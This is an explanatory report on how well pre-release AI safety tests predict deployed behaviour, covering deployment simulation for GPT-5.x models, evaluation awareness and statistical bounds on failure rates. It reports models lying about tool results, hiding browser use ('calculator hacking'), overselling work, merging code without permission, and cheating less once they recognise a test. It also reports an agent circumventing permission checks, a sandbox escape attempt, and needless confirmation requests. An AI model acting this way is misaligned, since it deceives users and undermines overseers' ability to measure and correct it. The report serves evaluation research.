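Some conclusions don't depend on the mix of settings. If a model fails in no more than 0.1% of cases in every kind of setting, it fails in no more than 0.1% of cases overall, because an average can't be higher than its largest component. Likewise, a new model that is safer than the old one in every kind of setting is safer under any mix of them. These arguments still require tests of every kind of setting and a stable failure rate within each one. But a developer who uses them doesn't have to predict what people will do,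 a prediction that Mukundan and colleagues think nobody can justify.

Their objection therefore works best against a single average that a developer presents as a guarantee, and less well against a range or separate results for each kind of setting. It is strongest for long conversations and agents, where the model's own behaviour creates much of the setting in which it later acts. Even last month's logs of such use partly reflect the previous model's behaviour.

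### What usage logs can add

Logs contain ratings and outcomes as well as settings, but using them to compare models without running tests can mislead. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) explains that users choose their model, and the reasons for the choice may also affect the score. For example, a reader who likes concise writing may pick a model known for it and then rate it highly. A programmer with an unusually difficult project may pick a different coding assistant from everyone else, and that assistant then looks bad because the project was hard.

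Jin and Syrgkanis prove that a developer can get around this with two other sources. One is a small experiment that assigns models to users at random, which shows how good a given reply to a given request is. The other is a simulator that replays stored requests through each model to find out what it would have written. The value of a model is then

value = average over requests of (average score of the replies that the model would write to that request)

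where the simulator supplies the replies and the experiment supplies the scores. The large log of ordinary use isn't needed for a valid comparison. It can make the estimate more precise, though no single method of using it came out best in all their tests, which covered summarising and coding.

This result has three limits that matter for testing before release. The proof covers only models that took part in the random experiment, so a developer would have to give the unreleased model to some real users first. It also covers only single replies, because in a longer exchange, what the user writes next depends on things about the user that the stored request doesn't contain. Finally, the experiment must have the same mix of requests as the target population. If it doesn't, Jin and Syrgkanis refer the reader to transportability methods.

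Scores from a live trial can be misleading, as they were in OpenAI's trial of the sycophantic GPT-4o update. Randomly assigning users to models removes only the bias that comes from users choosing their own model.

### Correcting for the wrong raters

The people who grade replies may also differ from the people who will read them. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a healthcare chatbot whose users are mostly older women, while its developer collects ratings from online workers, who tend to be younger and better educated than average. Some workers also skip the most disturbing material, so the ratings omit the cases that matter most for safety.

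One solution is to have an LLM judge play a rater of the right age and background. Another is to give more weight to the few human raters who resemble the users. Neither is reliable alone. The simulated raters may not judge as real people do, and the weights can become enormous when the material is text, since almost every conversation is unique. Guerdan and colleagues combine the two:

estimate = average predicted rating in the target population + weighted average of (human rating − predicted rating) in the tests

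The predictions come from a statistical model that uses the simulated ratings as one of its inputs. Suppose the model predicts that the target users would judge 4% of replies unsafe. In the tests, after weighting, people judged replies unsafe 1 percentage point more often than the model had predicted, so the corrected estimate is 5%.

The method is called doubly robust because it works if either the predictions or the weights are good enough, and a developer doesn't need to know which. Accurate predictions leave little to correct, and when the predictions are poor, the second term removes the error if the weights are right. In simulations based partly on real ratings of chatbot conversations, the method's confidence intervals stayed reliable under more sampling bias than those of the existing methods.

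This helps a developer that has some ratings from the right kind of people but not enough. The conditions behind the transport formula still apply. Guerdan and colleagues assume that a rater with given characteristics would give a given reply the same rating in the tests as in use. The correction also relies on human ratings from people like the target users. If the developer has no ratings from women over 70, there are none to weight, and the estimate for that group depends entirely on how well a language model can imitate them.

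## How well do results from before release match behaviour after release?

Once people are using a model, its developer can count the failures and compare them with the pre-release test results. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* for four models that OpenAI released between August 2025 and March 2026. The models were the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before they answer. The forecasts came from deployment simulation, in which the unreleased model continues conversations that people had with its predecessor.

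### How deployment simulation works

The method has five steps:

1. The developer picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. It removes identifying details and keeps each conversation up to that message.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
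4. The developer adds any new kinds to its list, fixes the grading instructions for each one, and has an LLM judge count the failures. The share of replies that fail is the forecast.
5. After release, the same judge grades real replies from the new model, and the developer compares the two rates.

Sampling messages at random gives each kind of message the right weight in the transport formula. If 3% of messages come from people asking about their medication, about 3% of the simulated replies will be to such people. The developer doesn't have to estimate that share, or even think of medication as a topic.

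The simulation stops after one reply, so it can't show how a user would have reacted. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve the forecasts. But they were forecasting failures that a judge can detect in a single reply, so the result may not hold for harms that build up over a conversation.

The comparison in step 5 also misses any harm the judge can't detect. The judge is the same before and after release, so such a harm will be missing from both counts, and the forecast will look accurate. To detect deception, the judge often relies on the model's written reasoning, which may be harder to read in future models.

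### How good were the forecasts?

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations, 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 kinds of failure. Eleven involved forbidden content, such as hate or help with violence, and nine involved misaligned behaviour, such as lying about what a tool had returned.

For GPT-5.4, the team publicly registered its forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. The team then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the real failure rates. The main results use the April forecasts. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are retrospective.

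The team compared its method with two simpler ones. The first used OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, the standard tests built from real conversations that earlier models had handled badly. The second assumed that the new model would fail as often as the old one.

Simulation usually predicted correctly whether a failure would become more or less common. Across the three releases, the real rate of a forbidden-content failure changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). Over all 20 kinds of failure, including those that Challenging Prompts don't cover, simulation got the direction right for about 84% of changes that large.

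Much of the gap between 92% and 54% comes from one category. Three of the 13 cases concerned extremist content, where no model failed on Challenging Prompts, so the method predicted no direction of change. Without those three cases, simulation was right in 9 of 10 and Challenging Prompts in 7 of 10. The excluded cases still count in simulation's favour, because prompts that every model passes can't reveal a change. When the team counted small changes too, simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16.

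Forecasting the actual rate was harder. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate, but they separated rare failures from common ones very well (correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale). The table shows three of the better forecasts for GPT-5.4, followed by three of the worst.

| Failures per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, real use | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real use |
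|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted that this would almost disappear, but it became three times as common, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21. The forecast for emotional reliance is arguably more worrying. The simulation predicted a slight fall, but the real rate rose about two and a half times.

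Overall, simulation did not beat the assumption of no change. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how surprising it made the real count. If a judge finds *K* failures in *N* replies and the forecast rate was *p*, the score is

−[*K* × log *p* + (*N* − *K*) × log(1 − *p*)] / *N*

where lower is better. Simulation had the better score for 11 of the 20 kinds of failure, but its average was slightly worse. The large success on lying about tools did not make up for the errors on made-up facts and calculator hacking. An earlier version of the analysis had put simulation slightly ahead, though not significantly. It contained a copying error that gave GPT-5.2's rate of made-up facts as 74 per 100,000, which made the no-change assumption look much worse than it was.

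Simulation's advantage over Challenging Prompts is also less certain for rates than for directions. Simulation was closer for 6 of 9 kinds of failure, and the difference in average score was barely significant (*p* = 0.047). But the team corrected a mistake in the Challenging Prompts estimates after seeing the real results, and warns that this comparison therefore no longer counts as a confirmed prediction.

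The no-change assumption was hard to beat because GPT-5.4 behaved much like GPT-5.2 in many respects. When the real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, simulation did better than that assumption in 8 of 11 cases. Developers most want to know about these cases, but nobody can identify them before release.

Simulation may have predicted the direction of changes better than the rates themselves because a direction comes from comparing two simulations. If the simulated environment makes every model look 40% less abusive than it is, the forecasts will be too low, but the ranking of the models won't change. A developer could correct for this by multiplying the old model's real rate by the ratio of the new model's simulated rate to the old model's. With the published figures, this would have forecast 54 harassing replies per 100,000 from GPT-5.4, closer to the real rate of 63.4 than the direct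 forecast of 36.5. For non-violent crime, however, it would have made the forecast worse, changing it from 12.0 to 8.0 when the real rate was 11.4.

The audit in step 3 has had only one real test. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and OpenAI did not know about it before the release. The team later found it by running the audit on a simulated release of GPT-5.1. For GPT-5.4, the team predicted that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur in more than about 0.003% of replies, and an audit of real conversations found none. A failure at that rate would appear about 20 times in 700,000 conversations. The team assumed that its audit would catch anything that appeared at least ten times, but one detection of a fairly common behaviour is weak evidence for that.

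### Where the errors came from

A forecast can go wrong because people have different conversations with the new model, or because the simulated environment differs from the real product. To separate the two, the team had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own real conversations. Let *F* be the forecast, *A* the actual rate, and *M* the rate in these rewritten replies. Then

*F*/*A* = (*F*/*M*) × (*M*/*A*)

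*F* and *M* come from the same model in the same simulated environment, so *F*/*M* measures the effect of the changed conversations. *M* and *A* come from the same model and the same conversations, so *M*/*A* measures the effect of the environment. The two errors can partly cancel, which can make a forecast look more accurate than it should. If the changed conversations halved the forecast and the environment multiplied it by 1.6, the forecast would be 0.8 of the true rate.

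Most of the largest errors came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been off by a factor of only about 2.5, so the environment must account for at least an eightfold error on calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from ChatGPT's, and they say they have since dealt with this. If they are right, the method should now work better than it did here, but a new set of forecasts is needed to confirm that.

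Surprisingly, differences in who used the new model and what they asked for mattered less over a few months than getting the software right. These differences might matter more after a big change. Replaying old conversations can't show how people will use a feature that didn't exist when those conversations took place.

For the typical kind of failure, rates also varied more while one model was in use than between that model and the next. OpenAI's changes to the system prompt during that time probably explain some of this variation. The team sampled conversations from a long period and now thinks it would have been better to use only the most recent ones.

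### The traffic that the study left out

Deployment simulation is supposed to solve the problem of missing settings, but this study had several of its own. Williams and colleagues used conversations only from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out:

- Temporary Chats, a ChatGPT mode for conversations that the user doesn't want to keep
- ChatGPT Enterprise, which companies buy for their staff
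- the API
- Codex
- OpenAI's own employees
- any conversation with an attached file, because the team's software couldn't process it

The results therefore describe ordinary chats between consumers and ChatGPT. Nobody has checked these forecasts for models that run under a shop's own system prompt, work as agents in a company's code, or read an attached document containing a hidden malicious instruction. People may also save their most sensitive questions for Temporary Chats, but the study can't show whether they do or whether the models handle those questions worse.

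These are failures of positivity, meaning that the missing traffic had no chance of being sampled, so analysing ten million conversations instead of 1.3 million would not help. Some gaps look easy to close. For example, OpenAI could presumably extend its software to handle attachments. Enterprise and API traffic will be harder to include because customers may not agree to its use, and the companies that run those products may have to do their own simulations. In the meantime, a forecast made this way should list the traffic it is based on, as this one does.

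Simulations can also miss rare disasters. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 10% chance of containing it. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling the conversations most likely to go wrong and correcting for this with weights. They also recommend keeping conventional stress tests for such risks. OpenAI does so, and its *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists deployment simulation alongside fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits.

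### Simulating an agent's tools

Agent sessions are much harder to replay than chats. A coding agent may call its tools hundreds of times in one task, and each result depends on files and services that have changed since the original run. The developer can't safely connect an unreleased model to the live systems either, because it might leak data or delete files during the test.

Williams and colleagues tried having a second language model invent the tools' responses. In a trial separate from the ChatGPT forecasts, they used about 120,000 Codex tasks from OpenAI's own employees, choosing only from tasks for which they could recover the state of the code. GPT-5.4 had carried out the original tasks, GPT-5.5 took over as the model under test, and another copy of GPT-5.4 played the tools. It had four aids:

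- The original run. If the new model makes the same call as the old one, it gets the same result. This also reproduces network failures and crashes, which matter because unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour.
- A copy of the code as it stood at the time, in a sealed container where the simulator could run commands.
- A searchable collection of calls and responses from other tasks.
- Read-only access to network services.

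To check how realistic the simulations were, the team showed a GPT-5.4-based judge the start of a task and two continuations, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. Without the aids, the judge mistook the simulated continuation for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all four aids, it did so 49.5% of the time, about the same as guessing. The team also had GPT-5.4 redo its own tasks with simulated tools, and it misbehaved at rates similar to those in the real runs.

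The second check is more convincing, because a developer needs the simulation to produce the right behaviour, whether or not it looks real. But it covered a model repeating its own work. The paper gives forecasts for GPT-5.5 but no real rates to compare them with. The original run is also least useful when the new model does something its predecessor never tried. For example, OpenAI's long-running model would have departed from the original run as soon as it tried to escape its sandbox, and the simulator would then have had to predict how the sandbox would respond.

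### Can outsiders use public conversations instead?

Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations, to find out what outside evaluators could do without OpenAI's logs, which only OpenAI has. Researchers gathered WildChat in 2023 and 2024 by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to share their chats. Williams's team had newer models rewrite the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations.

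Forecasts based on WildChat were less accurate than those based on recent ChatGPT traffic but still useful. They were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75. They also correctly identified which of two models would do better in 63.9% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five models, adding GPT-5 and the older o3. Their forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate 95% of the time. The real rates ranged over a factor of 10,000, so the forecasts could still distinguish a common failure from a rare one. WildChat conversations also triggered calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at close to the real rate, although they predate that behaviour by more than a year.

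The results were far worse for six kinds of failure that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agents, such as lying about tools, falsely claiming to have finished work, and promising to continue in the background. Errors in these categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. A few extreme cases probably account for much of that figure, because the average error for all eight misalignment categories, which include these six, was only a factor of 3.6. (The two averages must have been calculated differently.) Even so, larger errors for these failures make sense, because about two thirds of the sampled conversations contain no more than two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting. The real rates in the comparison also came from ChatGPT, where agent tasks are less common than in Codex, so WildChat would presumably be even worse for predicting rates in Codex.

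Outside evaluators usually can't see a model's reasoning. Hiding it from the judge raised the average error for misalignment only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. But the error roughly tripled in the category where the model presents an uncertain answer as certain, since its doubts may appear only in the reasoning.

Public conversations also let evaluators compare companies. Sheahan and Carroll ran 15 models from four developers on 10,000 WildChat prompts and had GPT-5.4 flag any reply it considered misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that uses elaborate scenarios to elicit deception and other serious misbehaviour. The two rankings of these 11 models were almost identical. Everyday lapses may predict serious ones, or Petri's overall score may mostly reflect everyday lapses too, in which case the agreement is no evidence about the serious ones.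 Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right, and they acknowledge that GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, may favour other OpenAI models.

In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, some from a public dataset called SWE-chat and the rest from Zhang's colleagues at Transluce. In the SWE-chat sessions, 1.9% contained a severe case of an agent evading review, for example by merging code without permission, and 1.8% contained a severe case of an agent overselling its results. Transluce's 3,671 sessions contained no severe evasion, and 0.1% contained severe overselling. Chance alone can't explain the difference, but the users, projects and models all differed, so the cause isn't clear. Although both sets of sessions come from real use, the failure rate in one would be a very poor estimate of the rate in the other.

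Outsiders can also work inside the company that holds the private data. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (November 2026) describes a six-week arrangement for Transluce staff to work inside OpenAI and judge how well the company's alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception.

### How often models recognise a test

Williams and colleagues also measured evaluation awareness in three ways, using GPT-5.2. First, they gave a fresh copy of the model the full record of a conversation or task and asked whether it was a test. Second, they checked whether the model had written, unprompted, in its reasoning that it was in an alignment test. Third, they looked for "metagaming", or reasoning about how someone would grade or oversee the work.

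| Share of conversations or tasks | Ordinary tests | Real ChatGPT use |
|---|---|---|
| A fresh copy classifies it as a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| The reasoning mentions an alignment test | 1.20–26.80% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| The reasoning contains metagaming | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |

Simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of real ones on all three measures. On the first measure, this means the fresh copy would have judged at most about 14% of the simulated conversations to be tests. This is probably the study's clearest success, and it is unsurprising because a real person wrote every user message.

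The fresh copy easily recognised the ordinary tests, many of which read like exam questions or asked for a file called "solution.py". When it mistook real conversations for tests, people were mostly trying out the model's abilities or getting help with homework. OpenAI points out that many of its own standard tests also start from real conversations and are not as easy to recognise. The near-perfect detection rates apply to benchmarks and invented scenarios.

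Newer models seem to consider far more often that they might be in a test. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). The closest figures for GPT-5.2 are in the second row of the table, but they come from different tests, and a model can consider that it is being tested without believing it.

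None of these numbers measures whether awareness changed the model's behaviour. Anthropic's audits come closer, because they count only transcripts in which awareness affected a choice. That share rose from 32% for Claude Opus 5 to 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2, as cheema reports. It doesn't measure whether awareness made the models look safer or less safe.

Experiments can measure how being told about a test affects a model's behaviour by changing only what the model reads about the test. *WARP*, a study of browser agents, covers six models on four prompt-injection benchmarks. When the researchers added a statement that the task was an evaluation, the attackers' success rate on one benchmark fell by 10.9 percentage points. An unrelated statement of the same length had no such effect. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, put Claude Fable 5.2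 in an environment designed to tempt it to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When a line at the top said that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, the model cheated in 7%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the figures come from a single environment.

In both experiments, the models behaved better when they had been told about the test. These results give reason to expect that safety tests make a model look safer than it is.

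### When a test makes a model look worse

An OpenAI study, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), compared how six models behaved as agents in safety tests and in similar situations during real use. The tests were long tasks in which the agent came across a warning, restriction or obstacle and had to decide how to respond. All six models handled these situations properly less often in the tests than in real use, and for some the gap was substantial.

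One possible reason for the gap is that the tests were harder. Test designers look for difficult cases, and two situations that pose a comparable choice may still differ in how tempting the wrong option is. But Hsu and Arnesen found that the gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of the test's purpose. In a follow-up experiment on the tests, telling the agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose of the evaluation, or an incorrect one, changed the scores substantially, in opposite directions.

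This experiment is good evidence that a model's idea of a test's purpose can change its behaviour, because only the stated purpose varied. It doesn't show how much of the original gap came from this effect, and harder tests could still explain part of the gap.

A model's behaviour can depend on what it thinks is being tested. Suppose a permission check blocks an agent that is fixing a program. The agent will probably stop and ask if it concludes that someone is testing its respect for rules, but it may treat the check as part of the task and look for a way around it if it concludes that someone is testing its skill. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* describes a similar pattern in chat. Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, was 24 to 46 percentage points more likely to comply with a request when it reasoned that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions than when it reasoned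 that the user was testing its limits.

Tests before release can make an agent look safer or less safe than it is after release. Suppose, as an invented example, that an agent breaks a rule in 5% of real tasks, 1% of tasks it thinks are safety tests, and 12% of tasks it thinks are skill tests. If it thinks 80% of a developer's tests are safety tests and the rest are skill tests, the measured rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 12%, or 3.2%, which is lower than the real rate. If the proportions are reversed, the measured rate is 9.8%, almost twice the real rate. The agent recognises every test as a test in both cases, so a detection rate of 96% or 100% is a reason to distrust a score but doesn't show whether to correct it up or down.

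This also complicates the usual remedies for evaluation awareness. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations*, a survey, lists three: making tests more like real use, keeping information about tests out of the training data, and suppressing the model's awareness that it is being tested. Suppression could make a score less accurate if it removed only one of the model's two interpretations of the test. More realistic tests seem less likely to have this problem, because a model that mistakes a test for ordinary work won't try to guess the test's purpose.

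Hsu and Arnesen have started to directly track the gap between test results and behaviour in real use. This requires a model that people are already using, so a developer would have to assume that the next model will have a similar gap. That assumption can fail. The line about measuring agent behaviour sharply reduced cheating in Anthropic's Fable 5.2 but had barely affected Fable 5.1, whose cheating rate went from 57% to 53%.

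## How large could the failures in untested settings be?

A developer that hasn't tested a setting can still work out how much that setting could add to the overall failure rate. In the invented example below, a session is one chat conversation or one agent run. A session fails if the model misbehaves at any point in it, and the failure rate is the share of sessions that fail.

### A worked example

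| Setting | Share of sessions | Share of tests | Failure rate in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| English chat | 45% | 80% | 0.1% |
| Chat in other tested languages | 25% | 20% | 0.3% |
| Chat in untested languages | 10% | none | unknown |
| Long agent runs | 20% | none | unknown |

The average over the whole test suite is 0.80 × 0.1% + 0.20 × 0.3%, or 0.14%. That figure gives English too much weight. The tests cover 70% of sessions, made up of 45 points in English and 25 in the other tested languages, so the failure rate in tested use is

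(45 × 0.1% + 25 × 0.3%) / 70 = 0.17%

This correction needs no new tests, but it still leaves out 30% of sessions. Failures in the tested settings make up 0.45 × 0.1% + 0.25 × 0.3%, or 0.12%, of all sessions. The overall failure rate is therefore 0.12% if the untested sessions never fail and 30.12% if they always do. A service with a million sessions a day would have between 1,200 and 301,200 failures a day.

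Suppose instead that the untested settings fail at most *k* times as often as the worst tested one, which fails in 0.3% of sessions. The upper limit is then

0.12% + 0.30 × *k* × 0.3%

| *k* | Highest rate in untested settings | Upper limit on the overall rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.21% |
| 5 | 1.5% | 0.57% |
| 20 | 6% | 1.92% |
| 100 | 30% | 9.12% |

With a *k* of 5, the untested 30% of sessions could cause almost four fifths of all failures. This share depends heavily on *k*, so the developer needs some evidence for the value it chooses.

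### Multiples for languages

In most comparisons of recent models, safety failures are at most about twice as common in other languages as in English. *RedVox* (2026) tested eight speech models in five languages and found unsafe responses to 5.1% of requests in English and 10.0% in the others. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) compared 14 models in four languages. Gemini 2.5 Flash changed the most, with a safety score of 0.65 in English and 0.53 across all four languages. If each language had the same number of prompts, its shortfall from a perfect score was about 1.5 times as large in the other three languages as in English. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00 throughout.

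*ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) reran the MultiJail benchmark on 13 models from 2025 and 2026. For every frontier model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the gap between low-resource and high-resource languages was within one percentage point. Some models have a multiple below 1 because they fail most often in English. The threefold gap and the jump from under 1% to 79% in the early studies are poor guides to current frontier models.

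However, a gap of one percentage point can be a large relative increase. If a model fails in 0.3% of English sessions, one more point raises the rate to 1.3%, more than four times as high. These studies also use harmful prompts on which many models fail often, which limits the possible relative increase. A model that fails on half the English prompts can't fail more than twice as often in any other language, while the rates in the invented example leave room for a much larger increase.

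Sometimes the multiple can't be calculated because the tested setting produced no failures. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), a small Llama model gave no unsafe responses to 75 English prompts, but gave 35 unsafe responses to 375 prompts in five other languages, a rate of 9.3%. With only 75 prompts, the true English rate could be as high as 4%, which would make the multiple about 2.3, or close to zero, which would make it very large.

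Five therefore seems a reasonable planning assumption for ordinary chat with a recent frontier model in a widely spoken language, though this is a judgement because none of these studies measured ordinary sessions. Widely spoken languages can also go untested. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 on single harmful requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian, but not in Spanish. In *RedVox*, the speech model Voxtral gave unsafe responses to 28% of requests in Spanish, 15 percentage points more than in English.

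### Multiples for agents

The multiples for agents vary far more. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) compares how eight open-weight models respond to the same harmful requests as ordinary chat and as tasks to carry out with tools. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison for five open-weight models in finance, healthcare, education and law. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) covers models that read images. In the table, a failure in chat is any harmful request that the model didn't refuse, and each multiple is the failure rate with tools divided by the failure rate in chat.

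| Study | Model | Failures in chat | Failures with tools | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rodríguez and colleagues | gpt-oss-20b | 0.2% | 20.6% | about 100 |
| Rodríguez and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | 3.2% | 70.5% | 22 |
| Rodríguez and colleagues | Ministral-3-8B | 27.5% | 54.6% | 2.0 |
| Gupta and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | 24.7% | 54.4% | 2.2 |
| Gupta and colleagues | Command R 7B | 33.3% | 11.2% | 0.3 |
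| *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* | Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.6% | 18.1% | 1.3 |

The multiple for gpt-oss-20b is large mainly because the model almost never failed in chat. Its failure rate rose by about 20 percentage points, less than the 27 points for Ministral, whose multiple is only 2. Command R looks safer with tools because it rarely used them. It called a tool for 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe.

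The scoring also differs between the two columns in the first two studies. Rodríguez and colleagues used an LLM judge for chat and a program that looked for particular tool calls in the agent tasks. Gupta and colleagues counted an agent run as unsafe only if it triggered one of 20 forbidden actions, such as changing a student's grade without authorisation. Their main result is that 10–52% of the requests a model had refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call when the model had tools. Cartagena and Teixeira's *Mind the GAP* (2026) reports the same pattern in six frontier models, even when the system prompt stressed safety.

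Anthropic's results can't be used to calculate how many times higher the failure rate is outside chat either, because each test used different requests. Claude Opus 5 gave harmful responses to 3.66% of harmful chat requests, and failed to refuse 11% of malicious coding requests and 6.25% of malicious computer tasks. Chat tests can also miss changes in how a model behaves as an agent. Opus 5.5 was only slightly worse than Opus 5 on single chat messages, but Anthropic found that it refused malicious agent requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

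None of these studies covers long agent runs. Most users in that setting want ordinary work done, and the danger is that the agent breaks a rule along the way. The multiple would also depend on the length of the run. If each of 200 independent actions were as likely to go wrong as one English chat session in the example, 18% of runs would contain a failure, which is 60 times the worst tested rate. No multiple for long agent runs is defensible, and even 20 may be too low.

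The developer can still assume a *k* of 5 for the untested languages and assume nothing about agents. The overall failure rate is then between 0.12% and 20.27%, and agent runs account for nearly all of that range. If the developer accepts an overall rate of 1%, agents can fail in at most (1% − 0.27%) / 0.20, or 3.65%, of runs. The developer has to test agents to find out whether they stay within that limit.

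### The rule of three

Testing can narrow the range quickly if the model does well. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent tests all come out clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. For small *p*, (1 − *p*)^*n* is close to e^(−*np*), which equals 5% when *np* is about 3. So

upper limit ≈ 3/*n*

Kaur (2026) gives the exact limit as 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. Drug companies use the rule of three for side effects that never appeared in their trials. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* adds that the rule works for subgroups, such as patients of one sex or age group.

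Suppose the developer runs 3,000 representative sessions in untested languages and 3,000 long agent runs, and finds no failures. The upper limit in each group is 0.1%, and the limit on the overall rate drops from 30.12% to

0.12% + 0.30 × 0.1% = 0.15%

Each group's limit has 95% confidence, but the confidence that both hold at once may be only about 90%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends a formula that lets researchers choose another confidence level. At 97.5% for each group, the 3 in the rule becomes 3.7 and the overall limit rises from 0.15% to 0.16%. Confidence in the original 0.15% limit is still higher than 90%, because the overall rate can stay below it even if one group exceeds its own limit. If the overall rate were above 0.15%, the chance of seeing no failures in either group would be at most about 1%.

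That calculation treats the tested rates as exact, which may be a bigger problem than the missing groups. Suppose the rates come from 8 failures in 8,000 English tests and 6 in 2,000 tests in other languages. The 95% upper limits are then 0.18% and 0.59%, so failures in the tested settings could be as high as 0.23% of all sessions instead of 0.12%. That increase is larger than the 0.03 percentage points allowed for the untested groups.

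The 3,000 sessions also have to be independent. Test designers often write many variations of one scenario, and a model that handles one variation well will probably handle the others well too. Statisticians correct for this with

effective number of tests = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

where *m* is the number of variations per scenario and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. With 120 scenarios, 25 variations of each and a *ρ* of 0.1, 3,000 sessions are worth only about 880. The limit for each group rises to roughly 0.34% and the overall limit to 0.22%. Kaur warns that this shortcut is only approximate.

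Finding no failures across a group is weak evidence about any one member. If the 3,000 chat sessions covered 30 languages equally, each language would have 100 tests and an upper limit of 3% on its failure rate. Failures can also go unnoticed. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical reviewers to ask how thoroughly a trial's investigators looked for harm before they trust a count of zero. If the LLM judge catches only half of all failures, the limit doubles.

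The test may find failures. If agents fail in 0.3% of runs, 3,000 runs will produce about nine failures. That result would still be useful, because the developer could replace its assumption about agents with a measured rate. But 3,000 ten-hour runs would take 30,000 hours of agent work, and a person or model would have to check the logs.

### How large are current tests?

Kaur examined eight widely used safety benchmarks, with between 250 and 2,100 prompts each. AdvBench, one of the best known, has 520. If a model gives no harmful responses to 520 prompts, the upper limit on its failure rate is 0.57%, or one in 174. With 2,100 prompts, the limit is 0.14%, or one in 701. The table shows the chance that a model with a given failure rate completes a benchmark without a failure.

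| True failure rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

These benchmarks can therefore detect common failures but are far too small to detect rare ones reliably. If a model fails on 1% of prompts, an evaluator needs 299 prompts to keep the chance of seeing no failures below 5%. At a failure rate of 0.1%, the evaluator needs 2,995, and none of the eight benchmarks has that many.

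Comparing two models takes even more prompts. An evaluator who wants an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% needs about 3,700 prompts for each model. The chance is 23% with AdvBench and 59% with the largest benchmark.

Kaur also argues against dismissing clean results altogether. If an evaluator is trying to tell a failure rate of 1% from one of 0.5%, a clean result on 520 prompts is about 14 times as likely at the lower rate, which is strong evidence for that rate. If the choice is between 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean result is only 1.3 times as likely at the lower rate. In that case, a single failure is stronger evidence than a clean result, though it is still weak.

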